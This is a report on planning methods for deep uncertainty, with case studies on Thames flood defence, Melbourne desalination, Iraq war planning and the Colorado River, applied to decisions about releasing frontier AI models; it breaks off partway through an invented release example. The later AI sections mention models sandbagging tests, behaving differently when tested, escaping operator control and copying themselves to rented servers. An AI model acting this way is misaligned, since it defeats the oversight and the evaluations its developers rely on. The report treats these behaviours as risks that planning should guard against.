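A table can also show that the options aren't good enough. Reed and Herman found that searching for new plans produced more robust results than choosing from a list prepared in advance, which tends to favour the status quo. Suppose the developer designs a staged release that it can reverse quickly, worth 50, 40, −5 and −50 in the four futures. Its average is 8.75, compared with 0 for holding back, and its largest regret is 50, compared with 100. Under maximin, the developer would still hold the model back, but under equal weights or minimax regret it would choose the new plan.

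## How do plans that change with new signals work?

A staged release does less damage in a bad future if the developer can quickly reverse it. River and coastal planners rely on the same idea over much longer periods. They start with measures that help in most futures, avoid steps that would rule out later choices, and decide in advance what would make them change the plan.

An adaptive plan of this kind needs signposts and triggers. A signpost is an indicator that planners watch, such as sea level. A trigger is the value of the signpost at which a planned action starts. In the Inland Empire simulations, the signpost was the water agency's average reserves, and the trigger was the reserve level at which the agency added new measures.

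### Finding the assumptions that could break

RAND developed Assumption-Based Planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when many of the Army's long-standing assumptions were failing. James Dewar and colleagues described the method in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993). It has five steps:

1. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and keep the important ones, meaning those whose failure would force a significant change in the plan.
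2. They look for assumptions that a plausible event could break during the life of the plan.
3. They choose signposts that would warn them that one of these assumptions was failing.
4. They take shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold.
5. They take hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Suppose an army plans to reinforce an ally by sea within 30 days. The plan assumes the ally's main port will be open. A new government might close it, or an enemy might buy missiles that can reach it. The signposts could be opinion polls and the enemy's arms purchases. A treaty and better air defences would be shaping actions. Storing tanks in a neighbouring country would be a hedge, which the army pays for even if the port stays open.

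Unlike scenario discovery, the method doesn't need a simulation, so it can help when nobody knows how to model the danger. But planners can miss an assumption that seems too obvious to write down. Anthropic's protection against biological misuse depended on its filters running wherever people used its models, but the filters were off on its contractors' platforms. A daily count of blocked requests on each platform would have been an easy signpost to monitor, with a count that stayed at zero as a good trigger.

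### Drawing a map of routes

Some plans need several changes of course, and an early choice can limit the later ones. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013), by Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues who worked on Dutch water policy, describes a method for making such plans. For each possible action, planners find the tipping point, the condition under which the action stops meeting its objective. For a sea wall, the tipping point is a particular sea level, and when it is reached depends on how fast the sea rises.

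Take an imaginary town with three possible defences:

| Defence | Works until the sea has risen by | At 5 mm a year | At 10 mm a year | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing wall | 40 cm | 80 years | 40 years | Already built |
| Raised wall | 80 cm | 160 years | 80 years | 10 years |
| Storm barrier | 200 cm | 400 years | 200 years | 30 years |

The town can raise the wall and build the barrier later, or go straight to the barrier. Planners draw these routes like a metro map, with a line for each action that ends at its tipping point and stations where the town can change to another line. They compare the routes by cost and side effects, then commit only to the first part of one route. If a new forecast doubles the expected rate of sea-level rise, planners move the tipping points to earlier dates but keep the same routes.

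The trigger has to come early enough to leave time for construction:

trigger = tipping point − rate of rise × time to build

At 10 mm a year, the sea rises 10 cm while the town raises its wall, so work has to start when the rise reaches 30 cm. To build the barrier without raising the wall first, the town would have to start at 10 cm. At 20 mm a year, the sea would rise 60 cm during the barrier's construction, which is more than the existing wall can take, so the town would have to raise the wall first.

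A map can also show dead ends. If the town lets people build houses against the wall, it may never be able to raise the wall. But keeping a route open often costs money. Reeder and Ranger's *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?* gives the example of a sea wall built with larger foundations than it needs today, so that engineers can raise it later instead of replacing it.

### The Thames Estuary plan

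London has the best-known plan of this kind. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, has protected the city from storm tides since the early 1980s. Its designers expected the barrier to last until 2030. In 2002 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, began work on Thames Estuary 2100, a plan for the rest of the century, and published the final version in 2012.

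The planners could not get a reliable probability for each possible sea level, because the climate models of the time left out important behaviour of ice sheets. Reeder, who worked at the agency, and Ranger report that the team first used an upper limit of 4.2 metres for the increase in extreme water levels by 2100, which includes storm surges as well as sea level rise. Later research lowered the limit to 2.7 metres and gave 90 centimetres as the most likely figure. The recommendations for the near future stayed the same despite the lower limit.

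They stayed the same because the planners started with the defences instead of the forecasts. The planners worked out what water level would defeat the existing walls, when the barrier would no longer protect London from a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, and how far engineers could improve the barrier. At 5 metres of sea-level rise, it would become difficult to protect London in its current form. The planners then put together routes to deal with each of these levels. All the routes began with maintaining and improving the existing system, so nobody had to choose a new barrier yet.

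The Environment Agency checks ten indicators for its Thames Estuary plan every five years and updates the whole plan every ten. The indicators in its monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), include sea level, river flows, the condition of the flood walls, the number of times the Thames Barrier closes, the number of people at risk, and public attitudes to flooding. The review found that the sea at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, had risen by an average of 1.4 mm a year since 1911 but by 3.6 mm a year since 1990. The agency based its new deadlines on the highest of the official 2018 projections, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100.

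The first full update followed in 2023. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists most of the changes:

| Deadline | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Raise the defences upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Have the upgraded or new barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |
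| Raise the upstream defences again | 2100 | 2090 |

The agency moved the date for choosing a barrier ten years earlier because it had decided that it needed 30 years for planning, approval and construction, instead of 20. The date for having the barrier ready did not change. The 2012 plan had favoured either upgrading the existing barrier or building a new one downstream at Long Reach, but the costs and benefits of the options had since moved much closer together. The agency therefore kept all the options open and will reassess them by 2030.

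This flexibility can require reserving resources that are never used. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* describes seven options, and the agency needs rights to land for all of them until it chooses one. Demand for land along the estuary is very high, so reserving a site for a barrier it never builds is a real loss.

The earlier date for the upstream walls shows how hard it can be to choose a trigger. If the barrier closes more than about 50 times a year on average, engineers won't have enough time to maintain it. Higher walls upstream let the agency leave the gates open for more tides. But the number of closures is hard to use as a trigger for raising the walls, because it varies enormously from year to year. There were 50 closures in 2013–14, but Carbon Brief found that only five of the first 43 were for tides, and the rest were for floodwater coming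 down the river. By 2021 the agency still hadn't found a statistically significant increase in closures.

Instead, the agency relied on a simulation of future closures. The simulation, described in Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, combines sea-level rise with storm surges, river flow, errors in tide forecasts and natural cycles in the tides. Its results helped move the deadline from 2065 to 2050. Even an adaptive plan depends on forecasts if the action takes decades, because the signpost may not change clearly until it is too late to act.

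The 2023 dates may already be too late. In August 2026, The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Environment Agency officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. They expected 50 closures a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls. A new barrier could take 30 years to build, so the government would have to decide by 2030 to have one by 2060, and should have decided in 2020 to have one by 2050. Upgrading the existing barrier might be quicker. A new barrier would cost at least £20 billion, more than the £16.2 billion that the Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* had estimated for the entire plan up to 2100.

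The plan also maps options only up to a certain sea level. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) describes a study projecting that British seas will rise by 0.4 to 0.6 metres by 2100, but by more than 15 metres by 2300 in a reasonable worst case in which ice sheets become unstable. That is three times the level at which protecting London in its current form becomes difficult. *Adaptation thresholds and pathways for tidal flood risk management in London*, by Hall, Harvey and Manning, examines adaptation pathways up to 2300 and finds that the city might eventually need a permanently closed barrier, with pumps to lift the whole river over it.

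### The timing condition

An adaptive plan can prevent a harm only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time from the first signal to the harm

*Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, a 2008 paper on the Thames, includes a diagram of how this works for a single threshold. Planners extrapolate an indicator's recorded values to estimate when it will reach the threshold. They subtract the time needed for planning and construction to get the latest date for a decision. Since the forecast may be wrong, they then move the decision earlier to allow for the fastest plausible rise.

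For the Thames, detecting a change might take five years, because one that starts just after a review may go unnoticed until the next. If the decision takes another five years and construction takes 30, London needs 40 years' warning. That is a long time, but the sea rises slowly, and tide gauges have recorded its level for more than a century.

AI developers work on a very different timescale. Detection through a laboratory trial like Active Site's takes about eight months from the first session to the published results, and by then developers have moved on to newer models. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) suggests that public bodies set automatic if-then triggers for AI and review their arrangements every three or six months. Even with half-yearly reviews, a developer that released a new model every two months could release three between reviews.

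On the Thames, construction takes most of the time. AI developers can often act much faster. If the model runs on their own servers, they may be able to tighten a filter or cut off a user within a day. Detection is the bigger problem for them. Anthropic, for example, was slow to notice that its models had unintended access to the internet.

Some planned actions are slow too. Protecting a model's weights from a determined government could take years of security work. If a developer waits for a dangerous model before starting, it will have to pause until the security is ready or go ahead without it. It could start earlier by setting a lower trigger, as Google DeepMind does with its alert thresholds. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80, scores rise by five points a month, and the safeguards take four months to prepare. The trigger should then be 60, or 40 if scores rise twice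 as fast. But this calculation requires a score that rises with the danger and some idea of how fast it will rise.

### If-then commitments as adaptive plans

Frontier developers' safety frameworks already have much of the structure of an adaptive plan. Test results are signposts, capability thresholds are triggers, and stronger safeguards are planned actions. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with clear triggers and named groups that make the decisions. It also describes firm commitments to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards, though Anthropic has since dropped most of its own.

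Mengesha's main criticism is that the triggers are internal to each company and divided by type of danger. They measure what a model can do in tests, with few signposts for what is happening outside, such as the number of crimes involving AI. The frameworks also lack routes that several companies and governments have agreed to follow. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to make itself more capable. The existing frameworks have no explicit trigger or response for this, so the developer, the cloud providers and the government might have to work out what to do during the emergency.

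The signposts are the weakest part of such a plan for AI. A 10-centimetre rise on a tide gauge means that floodwater will stand about 10 centimetres higher against the walls, but a 10-point rise on a virology exam may make no difference to what a novice can do in a laboratory with a model's help. A model may also underperform on purpose, so its score might not trigger the planned response when it should.

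False alarms are a problem too. Suppose that one model in 20 is truly dangerous, and that a test sets off the trigger for 90% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. Out of 100 models, the test would flag four or five dangerous ones and 19 harmless ones, so about four alarms in five would be false. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a policy's credibility and create pressure to relax it. A company can tolerate many false alarms if the planned action is an extra filter, but it will soon doubt a trigger that keeps requiring it to cancel releases. It could set a low threshold for less disruptive safeguards and demand stronger evidence for more disruptive ones, provided that the less disruptive safeguards would contain the danger while it gathered that evidence.

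When the Environment Agency learned more about the sea, it changed the dates for raising the walls but kept the required heights. Anthropic instead redefined two of its thresholds, though a dangerous level of AI ability is much harder to define than a safe height for a wall.

### When waiting for a signal fails

Keeping an option open is most valuable when a mistake would be permanent. Suppose a developer is considering publishing a model's weights. It values publication at $100 million if the model is harmless, which it thinks is 95% likely, and at −$1 billion if the model is dangerous. The expected value of publishing now is $45 million. The developer could instead offer the model through its own servers for six months and then decide, though the delay would reduce the benefit of a harmless model to $80 million.

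If six months of use would certainly reveal the danger, waiting is worth $76 million, because the developer would publish the model only if it were harmless. If six months would reveal nothing, waiting is worth only $26 million. Waiting and deciding at once are worth the same when the developer has a 38% chance of spotting the danger in time. These figures assume that the model does no serious harm during the trial period and that there are no false alarms. An adaptive plan can therefore be worse than deciding at once if its signpost is poor enough. If publishing had a negative expected value before the trial, a trial that reveals nothing does not justify going ahead.

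Some harms may come without any earlier signal. If a model behaves well until it has an opportunity to escape its operators' control, the first clear sign of danger may be the escape itself, which leaves no time to prevent it. A model that recognises tests might also behave differently during them, whereas the sea doesn't change when someone reads a tide gauge.

Other harms can't be undone, so learning from the first one comes too late. London could build the Thames Barrier in response to the catastrophic flood of 1953 because the city and the country survived it. According to Mengesha, many researchers expect that harmful incidents or near misses will have to happen before governments accept costly restrictions on AI. Learning from incidents could work if the first serious one is small and resembles the larger ones to come, but not if it is an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control.

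Developers can sometimes gain time by increasing a model's abilities in small steps and giving access to a few users first, because problems may then appear while they are still minor. They can also respond faster if they agree in advance who can shut a system down, and practise doing it. But if a harm gives no warning, the protection has to be in place beforehand, and the developer has to fund it without ever seeing a signal that it is needed.

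## Where have scenario and robustness methods failed?

Protection that must be in place before any warning may turn out to be unnecessary. Planners who prepare for many futures can leave out the one that happens, treat an extreme case as a prediction, or find a good plan that the parties refuse to adopt. Few plans made with RDM have reached the end of the period they cover, so most known failures involve older or looser versions of the same idea.

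### Paying for a drought that ended

South-eastern Australia had a severe drought from 1997 to 2009. In June 2007, when Melbourne's reservoirs were about 28% full, the state government announced that it would build a large desalination plant on the coast near Wonthaggi. The plant can produce 150 billion litres a year whatever the weather, about a third of what the city used at the time. A private consortium built it for about A$3.5 billion. To cover this, the public owes the consortium roughly A$600 million a year until 2039, even in years when the state orders no water.

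Heavy rain ended the drought before the plant was ready. When the plant was completed in December 2012, the reservoirs were about 80% full. The state ordered no water until 2016, and deliveries began in 2017. By then, the fixed payments had totaled about A$2.4 billion.

The government did not use RDM or a similar formal method, but it followed the same idea by choosing a source of water that would work even in the worst climate. Fire insurance isn't wasted just because the house doesn't burn down, but the premium may still have been too high. Suppose a serious failure of Melbourne's water supply would have cost A$30 billion. Paying A$600 million a year for the plant is then worthwhile if it reduces the yearly chance of such a failure by more than 2 percentage points. That might have seemed a safe assumption in 2007, but not in 2012, when the reservoirs were nearly full. The contract fixed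 the payments for almost three decades, so the state could not buy less protection when the risk fell.

A smaller plant would have cost less to leave idle, and so would a site with a finished design and planning permission, ready for construction if the drought continued. Sydney's planners chose the second option in 2006, with a trigger to start building when the reservoirs fell to about 30%. But the state government decided to go ahead in early 2007, when the reservoirs were still at about 34%, and Sydney's plant also spent years on standby after the rain returned. The plan failed because the politicians were unwilling to wait for the trigger, not because the analysis behind it was wrong.

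The case for Melbourne's desalination plant has become stronger since. The city's population has grown from under 4 million to more than 5 million, and the state ordered 125 billion litres of water in each of three consecutive years from 2019, in total about a fifth of the city's storage capacity. This use supports having some desalination, but it doesn't show that the state needed a plant of that size in 2012 or had to accept those terms. The planners had good reason to worry about drought, and the expensive mistakes were probably in how the government responded.

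### A stress test read as a forecast

In 2011 climate researchers published four scenarios so that modelling groups could use the same inputs. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it would cause by 2100. It assumed a large population, slow progress in energy efficiency and roughly a fivefold increase in coal use. This put it near the top of the range of published scenarios without climate policies. The researchers did not give any of the four a probability.

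Many scientists, journalists and officials nonetheless came to describe RCP8.5 as "business as usual", meaning what would happen if the world carried on as it was. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Emissions – the "Business as Usual" Story Is Misleading* (2020) that the policies of the time would lead to about 3°C of warming by 2100, compared with nearly 5°C under RCP8.5. If climate damage grows with the square of warming, it is almost three times as large at 5°C as at 3°C.

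Readers could easily mistake RCP8.5 for the expected future, because the 2011 paper that described it used the phrase "business as usual" and hundreds of studies then used the scenario. Researchers had a good technical reason to use it often, since strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation in a model.

Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 as a description of the real world in *RCP8.5 Tracks Cumulative CO2 Emissions* (2020). They argued that total emissions since 2005 had been within 1% of the scenario, and that it remained useful for planning up to 2050. They added that thawing permafrost and other feedbacks could release carbon the scenario did not count. Hausfather and Peters replied that the close match depended on land-use emissions, which were higher than the scenario assumed, while fossil fuel emissions were lower.

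A better defence is that RCP8.5 is a stress test. An engineer designing a sea wall to last a century has good reason to ask what would happen under extreme warming, as the Thames planners did with their highest sea levels. That defence doesn't cover a study that reports the damage under RCP8.5 as the result of doing nothing. The scenario was sound for its original purpose, but people misused it. The failure didn't involve a formal robustness method, since most of these studies weren't comparing plans.

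Hausfather and Peters wanted researchers to say how likely each scenario was. This is awkward for planners who leave out probabilities on purpose, because readers may then supply their own, and a scenario that appears in every study will seem likely. Planners can reduce the problem by publishing the probability at which the decision changes, so that readers know what they need to judge. For example, the city should build its reservoir if a dry future has more than a 10% chance.

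### Futures left off the list

During the 1990s, the US military planned mainly for two wars at once, usually against Iraq and North Korea. The Defense Department's September 2001 *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* replaced this with capabilities-based planning, in which planners would concentrate on how an enemy might fight instead of who the enemy might be or where the war would happen. Paul Davis of RAND, who did much to develop the approach, described it as planning under uncertainty for a wide range of challenges within a limited budget. Capabilities-based planning shares its reasoning with RDM, but the department could adopt it without simulating thousands of futures or using any particular robustness criterion.

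The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 and captured Baghdad in three weeks, but it was much less prepared for the aftermath. Looters stripped ministries and hospitals, and an insurgency grew over the following months. The United States had about 150,000 troops in the country that May. James Quinlivan, a RAND analyst, had found in a 1995 study that the hardest operations to restore order had needed about 20 soldiers or police officers per 1,000 inhabitants. At that ratio, Iraq's 25 million people would have required about 500,000.

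People inside the government had considered this future. In Desert Crossing, a 1999 war game, the military command responsible for the Middle East assumed a force of 400,000 and still found that removing Saddam Hussein might not bring stability. A month before the invasion, the Army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, told the Senate that the occupation would need several hundred thousand soldiers. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, called such estimates "wildly off the mark". *After Saddam* (Bensahel et al., RAND, 2008) concluded that the planners had relied on optimistic assumptions about the aftermath and had not prepared seriously for those assumptions to be wrong.

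Capabilities-based planning does not deserve most of the blame for this. The 2001 review had listed the ability to occupy territory among the things American forces should be able to do, and eighteen months was too short to rebuild an army. The defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, and his commanders decided the size of the invasion force. But the approach did not prevent the mistake either. A department can promise to prepare for a wide range of wars and still spend its money and attention on the kinds it prefers. In 2005 the department formally told the armed forces to give stability operations a priority comparable to combat, which was an admission that they had not done so before.

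A war game the previous summer had shown how planners can discard a scenario after someone has found it. Millennium Challenge 2002 was meant to test new ways of fighting. It cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people in simulations and live exercises. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing side, which represented a country in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the American side could not intercept them, then struck first with missiles and small boats. The attack sank 16 American ships, including an aircraft carrier.

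The organisers put the ships back and carried on. This was reasonable in itself, because thousands of troops were waiting for the live exercises and a war game can teach more than one lesson. But the organisers also restricted the opposing side, for example by telling it to reveal some of its air defences and not letting it attack certain troops as they landed. Van Riper gave up command of the opposing side in protest. The military later acknowledged in its own report that these limits had in effect scripted an American victory.

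Defenders of the exercise say the simulation placed the fleet unrealistically close to shore and exaggerated what small boats could do. If so, the organisers should have corrected those errors and let Van Riper attack again. Someone using RDM would have treated the sinking of the fleet as the most valuable result and looked for the conditions under which such an attack succeeds. The game was not a formal robustness analysis, but it found a serious weakness, as a stress test should. The failure came when the organisers protected the plan from the test and some officials still cited the result as support for the new ideas.

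### Seven states and one river

The Colorado River is a harder test for the formal methods, because planners there have used them on a large scale for more than a decade. The river supplies water to about 40 million people in seven American states and Mexico. A 1922 agreement and a later treaty give users rights to 16.5 million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot). The river no longer carries that much. The Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026), a collection of essays by academics and former officials, puts its average natural flow over the past seven years at 10.3 million acre-feet.

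In 2012 the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the main dams, and the seven states completed a study of the Colorado River basin's next 50 years. For its robust decision making (RDM) analysis, a RAND team led by David Groves combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of rules for running the reservoirs, which gave 23,508 futures. RAND's *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (2012) reported that shortages would occur in many plausible futures and that several remedies were consistently effective.

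The team also used scenario discovery to find when Lake Mead, the larger of the two main reservoirs, would fall dangerously low. This was likely if the river's long-term average flow stayed below 15 million acre-feet a year and its driest eight years averaged less than 13 million. The analysis has held up well. Flows since 2000 have averaged about 12 million, so conditions in the basin have resembled those the team warned about.

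But the study did not commit anyone to act on it. The states agreed on some further cuts in 2019, and the reservoirs kept falling. In August 2021 the federal government declared the river's first official shortage, and another for each of the next four years. Arizona, California and Nevada agreed to use 3 million acre-feet less in total by 2026, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Biden administration approves interim Colorado River cuts*. In its *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), the Bureau of Reclamation concluded that the measures of the past two decades had not been "sufficiently robust" to stop the decline.

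Many of the old rules were due to expire in 2026, and the Bureau of Reclamation used robustness methods again to compare replacements. Its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains why it did not rely on the percentage of simulations in which a reservoir fell too low. Scientists expected a drier river but disagreed on how much drier, and the percentage depended heavily on which flows the analysts simulated. The agency instead ran each option through 400 sequences of flow from three different starting levels, giving 1,200 futures. It ranked the options by satisficing, using standards such as keeping Lake Powell, the upstream reservoir, above 3,500 feet in every month until 2060. That is 10 feet above the minimum level at which its dam can generate electricity.

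Next, the agency used PRIM to find the conditions under which each option failed. It limited each rule to one measure of river flow so that the results would be easier to understand. One option, which tied releases of water to recent flows, was likely to let Lake Powell fall below 3,500 feet if the river averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over a decade. The worst decade on record, from 2012 to 2021, had averaged 11.8 million. Anyone who expected the future to be no wetter than the recent past would therefore expect this option to fail, whatever they thought about climate models.

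To help people use the results, the agency held training sessions for states, tribes and water districts, and published an online tool with which 791 registered users created 356 plans of their own. Some of these plans influenced the official options. Commenting on the draft in a letter published by Audubon (2026), a coalition called the analysis "an important step forward".

None of this produced an agreement. The states missed a federal deadline in November 2025 and another in February 2026. In the main dispute, according to *Arizona, California and Nevada would share cuts under federal proposal* (Yu, Pineda and Peterson, 2026), the three downstream states wanted all seven to accept specific cuts. The four upstream states (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) replied that mandatory cuts to their use would be illegal under the 1922 agreement.

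The federal government imposed its own plan in August 2026. Under the plan, it can cut the downstream states' use by up to 3 million acre-feet a year, out of a normal 7.5 million, and it resets the amount every two years until 2036. The upstream states face no mandatory cuts. Arizona loses 27% of its supply each year through 2028, according to WNYC's *Arizona's taps won't run dry, but water bills will go up*. Nevada loses 17% at first, but its government calculates that the state could eventually lose more than 70%, as Galang (2026) reports in *Nevada Files Lawsuit Against Department of the Interior*. Nevada sued three days after the federal government adopted the plan.

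Arizona asked to join the lawsuit in October, when the states' old agreements expired. By early December, Arizona, California and Nevada had sent the federal government a draft agreement on how to share their water cuts. Hager (2026), in *Arizona moves toward finalizing Colorado River agreement, but uncertainty in California remains*, reports that large farm and city water agencies within California still disagreed about it. The Colorado River Research Group writes that the system for governing the river "has collapsed" and that the courts are taking over from negotiation.

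The failure here was political, but the case also shows a limit of the methods. Their advocates point out that people can often agree on a plan without agreeing about the future. That works when the same plan is good for everyone, as it was for the council members who gave different odds but all had reason to build a reservoir. On the Colorado, people could accept every simulation and still disagree about who should give up water, because an option that keeps Lake Powell high in most futures may still be very bad for Arizona even if it is robust for the basin as a whole. The Thames planners had an easier task because a single agency was planning for one estuary.

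Analysts can look for this problem by measuring how each option affects each party. In *Power and Pathways* (2022), David Gold and colleagues tested whether a shared water plan for cities in North Carolina would give any of them a reason to abandon it. On the Colorado River, such a test might have found no plan that every state preferred to going to court. The negotiators would at least have learned early that better hydrology would not settle their dispute.

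The new federal plan is adaptive, since officials will adjust the cuts as conditions change. But the agency chose a ten-year framework instead of rules for about 20 years because the states had not agreed on anything longer. A flexible plan can be a way to postpone a disagreement, and these states will have to return to theirs every two years. The agency also warned that even unprecedented cuts might not stabilise the reservoirs in the driest futures, and ranking the options cannot help much if all of them fail.

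### Do scenarios improve decisions?

Experiments can compare planning methods directly, at least for small decisions. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), Min Gong, Robert Lempert and colleagues asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery. The participants had to balance several goals without knowing how the fishery would respond. They used a computer tool to explore a large set of strategies. The researchers gave them information about the future either as scenarios or as a forecast.

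Both groups explored the strategies in much the same way, but the group that saw scenarios was significantly more likely to choose strategies that performed well across the whole range of futures. The researchers attributed this mostly to the extra attention this group paid to the worst futures.

This is good evidence that the form of the information changes what people choose, but weaker evidence that scenarios lead to better results, because results depend on which future occurs. If the forecast is right, a robust strategy will often earn less than the one that best fits the forecast, and Melbourne paid for that kind of caution. The participants also had no money or jobs at stake in the fishery and did not have to satisfy rival fleets.

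Other experiments have found both benefits and harms. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013) that management students who completed a full scenario exercise were less affected by whether a problem was worded as gains or losses. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues studied experienced transport planners in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2015). After considering a scenario, the planners thought better or worse of an investment depending on how useful it was in that scenario, and they moved towards more flexible options. Their confidence in their judgements did not consistently fall, although advocates often recommend scenarios as a cure for overconfidence.

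In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported a more serious side effect. Experts who worked through detailed scenarios came to see too many of them as likely, because a vivid story makes its ending seem more probable. An expert might give three mutually exclusive outcomes chances of 50%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 120%. The same effect might lead people to choose a safer fishing strategy and also to believe that RCP8.5 was the expected future. Scenarios may therefore be more useful for finding weaknesses in a plan than for judging how likely those weaknesses are to matter.

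Researchers rarely follow a plan after it is adopted to see whether it worked better than the alternative would have. They more often report whether a method changed the ranking of options, or whether the participants found it useful. In business, much of the case for scenarios still rests on anecdotes about one company, Shell, whose planners had considered an oil crisis before the one in 1973.

A proper trial would be very difficult. Suppose that 20% of ordinary water plans fail and that a robustness method would halve that rate. Researchers would need about 200 plans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and they might have to follow them for decades. They could get an answer sooner by giving separate teams only the information that was available when past decisions were made, and asking each team to plan with a different method. The researchers would have to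 choose the decisions without regard to how they turned out, and disguise them so that no team recognised the events involved, such as a particular drought or war.

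## Can these methods guide the release of a frontier model?

People have proposed using Robust Decision Making (RDM) and related methods for AI since at least 2023, but hardly anyone has done so. *Rebooting AI Governance* (2023), an essay posted on forums about AI and philanthropy, sketched a possible study. Analysts would build a computer model in which developers, regulators, AI systems and members of the public each follow their own rules. They would vary the unknowns, such as how fast AI improves and how many secret laboratories exist. Then they would test combinations of policies, such as licences for developers and monitoring of the chip supply, in tens of thousands of futures. Three years later, *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a project proposal on the forum LessWrong, reported still no sign of anyone doing this for AI governance.

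The LessWrong proposal illustrates the idea with the board game Othello. A player could test simple strategies, such as always turning over the most pieces, in billions of simulated games and find out where each one fails. A programmer can simulate Othello because its rules are exact, but nobody knows the rules by which companies, governments and AI systems will behave. That is probably one reason most of the work on AI borrows RDM's ideas but leaves out the simulations.

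RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews forecasts of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. Nobody can have a track record on that question yet, and few researchers have independently tested the most influential forecasting models. Sarma and colleagues recommend using the forecasts to decide which futures to prepare for, and starting with measures that help in all of them, such as hiring government staff who can evaluate AI systems. They also recommend that planners agree on signs that would make them reconsider, such as AI automating more than half of AI research.

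Sarma and colleagues advise caution about trip wires that set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. But governments had never promised to act on those milestones, so this is weaker evidence against trip wires than it seems.

### Plans for when prevention fails

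Mengesha argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and assume that prevention will work. If a safeguard stops 99% of serious attempts at misuse, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 63%. The developer, the cloud companies and the government would then have to respond together, and they might never have discussed how. Mengesha accepts that prevention still matters most for existential risk, but thinks that extra effort may now do more good in preparing for failure.

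Mengesha's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel with rotating members. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for each relevant scenario, stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and point out gaps. It could publish the scenarios but restrict access to the plans.

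Suppose that in one scenario a model copies itself to rented servers. The developer's plan relies on the cloud company shutting the servers down within an hour, but the cloud company's plan allows three days for legal review. With a registry, they could discover this conflict before an emergency.

Companies have reasons not to take part, since a detailed plan costs money and limits what they can do later. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with government contracts or access to publicly funded computing. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. But someone has to decide whether the trigger has been met, which is difficult even for a developer's own staff.

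Mengesha also expects that some companies would file plans they could not or would not carry out, and that officials might mistake a full set of plans for readiness. The International Health Regulations, which require countries to report dangerous outbreaks, have a similar weakness, because many countries' ability to respond lags behind their formal commitments. Regular drills would help expose empty plans. The registry is still only a proposal.

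### What governments would need to be able to do

Britain's official risk register ranked pandemic influenza as the top threat from 2008 to 2020, and the country's preparations did not account for a disease that, like COVID-19, people could spread without symptoms. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* to argue that governments should focus less on which AI crisis is most likely and more on which abilities they would need in many different crises.

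They collected scenarios for loss of control, concentration of power, and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks. To avoid picking only the scenarios that came to mind, they chose three yes-or-no questions for each type, such as whether anyone intended the outcome, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. A skewed set of scenarios can skew the planning that follows. Of the 15 national planning scenarios used by American disaster planners, 12 involved terrorism, and the list of abilities the planners drew up was also weighted toward terrorism.

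The researchers then rated 13 of 65 government abilities against the scenarios. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13, with no substitute for any of them. If a government had an independent 95% chance of managing each of 12 tasks, it would have a 54% chance of managing them all.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules that Mengesha and colleagues tried, which suggests that a government could start with these without first deciding how cautious to be. But when they counted only abilities that would change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model already in use came first with 32%. The researchers did the ratings themselves, with at most two per judgement, and do not put much weight on the exact ranking.

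### A release in 81 futures

None of these studies simulates a decision to release a model, but a small invented example can show how one might work. Suppose a developer plans to offer a model through its own servers and is worried about criminals using it to attack companies. It is unsure about four things:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per week | 1 | 10 | 100 |
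| Share that safeguards miss | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Harm per success | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| Weeks until withdrawal | 1 | 4 | 16 |

The developer calculates the loss in each future like this:

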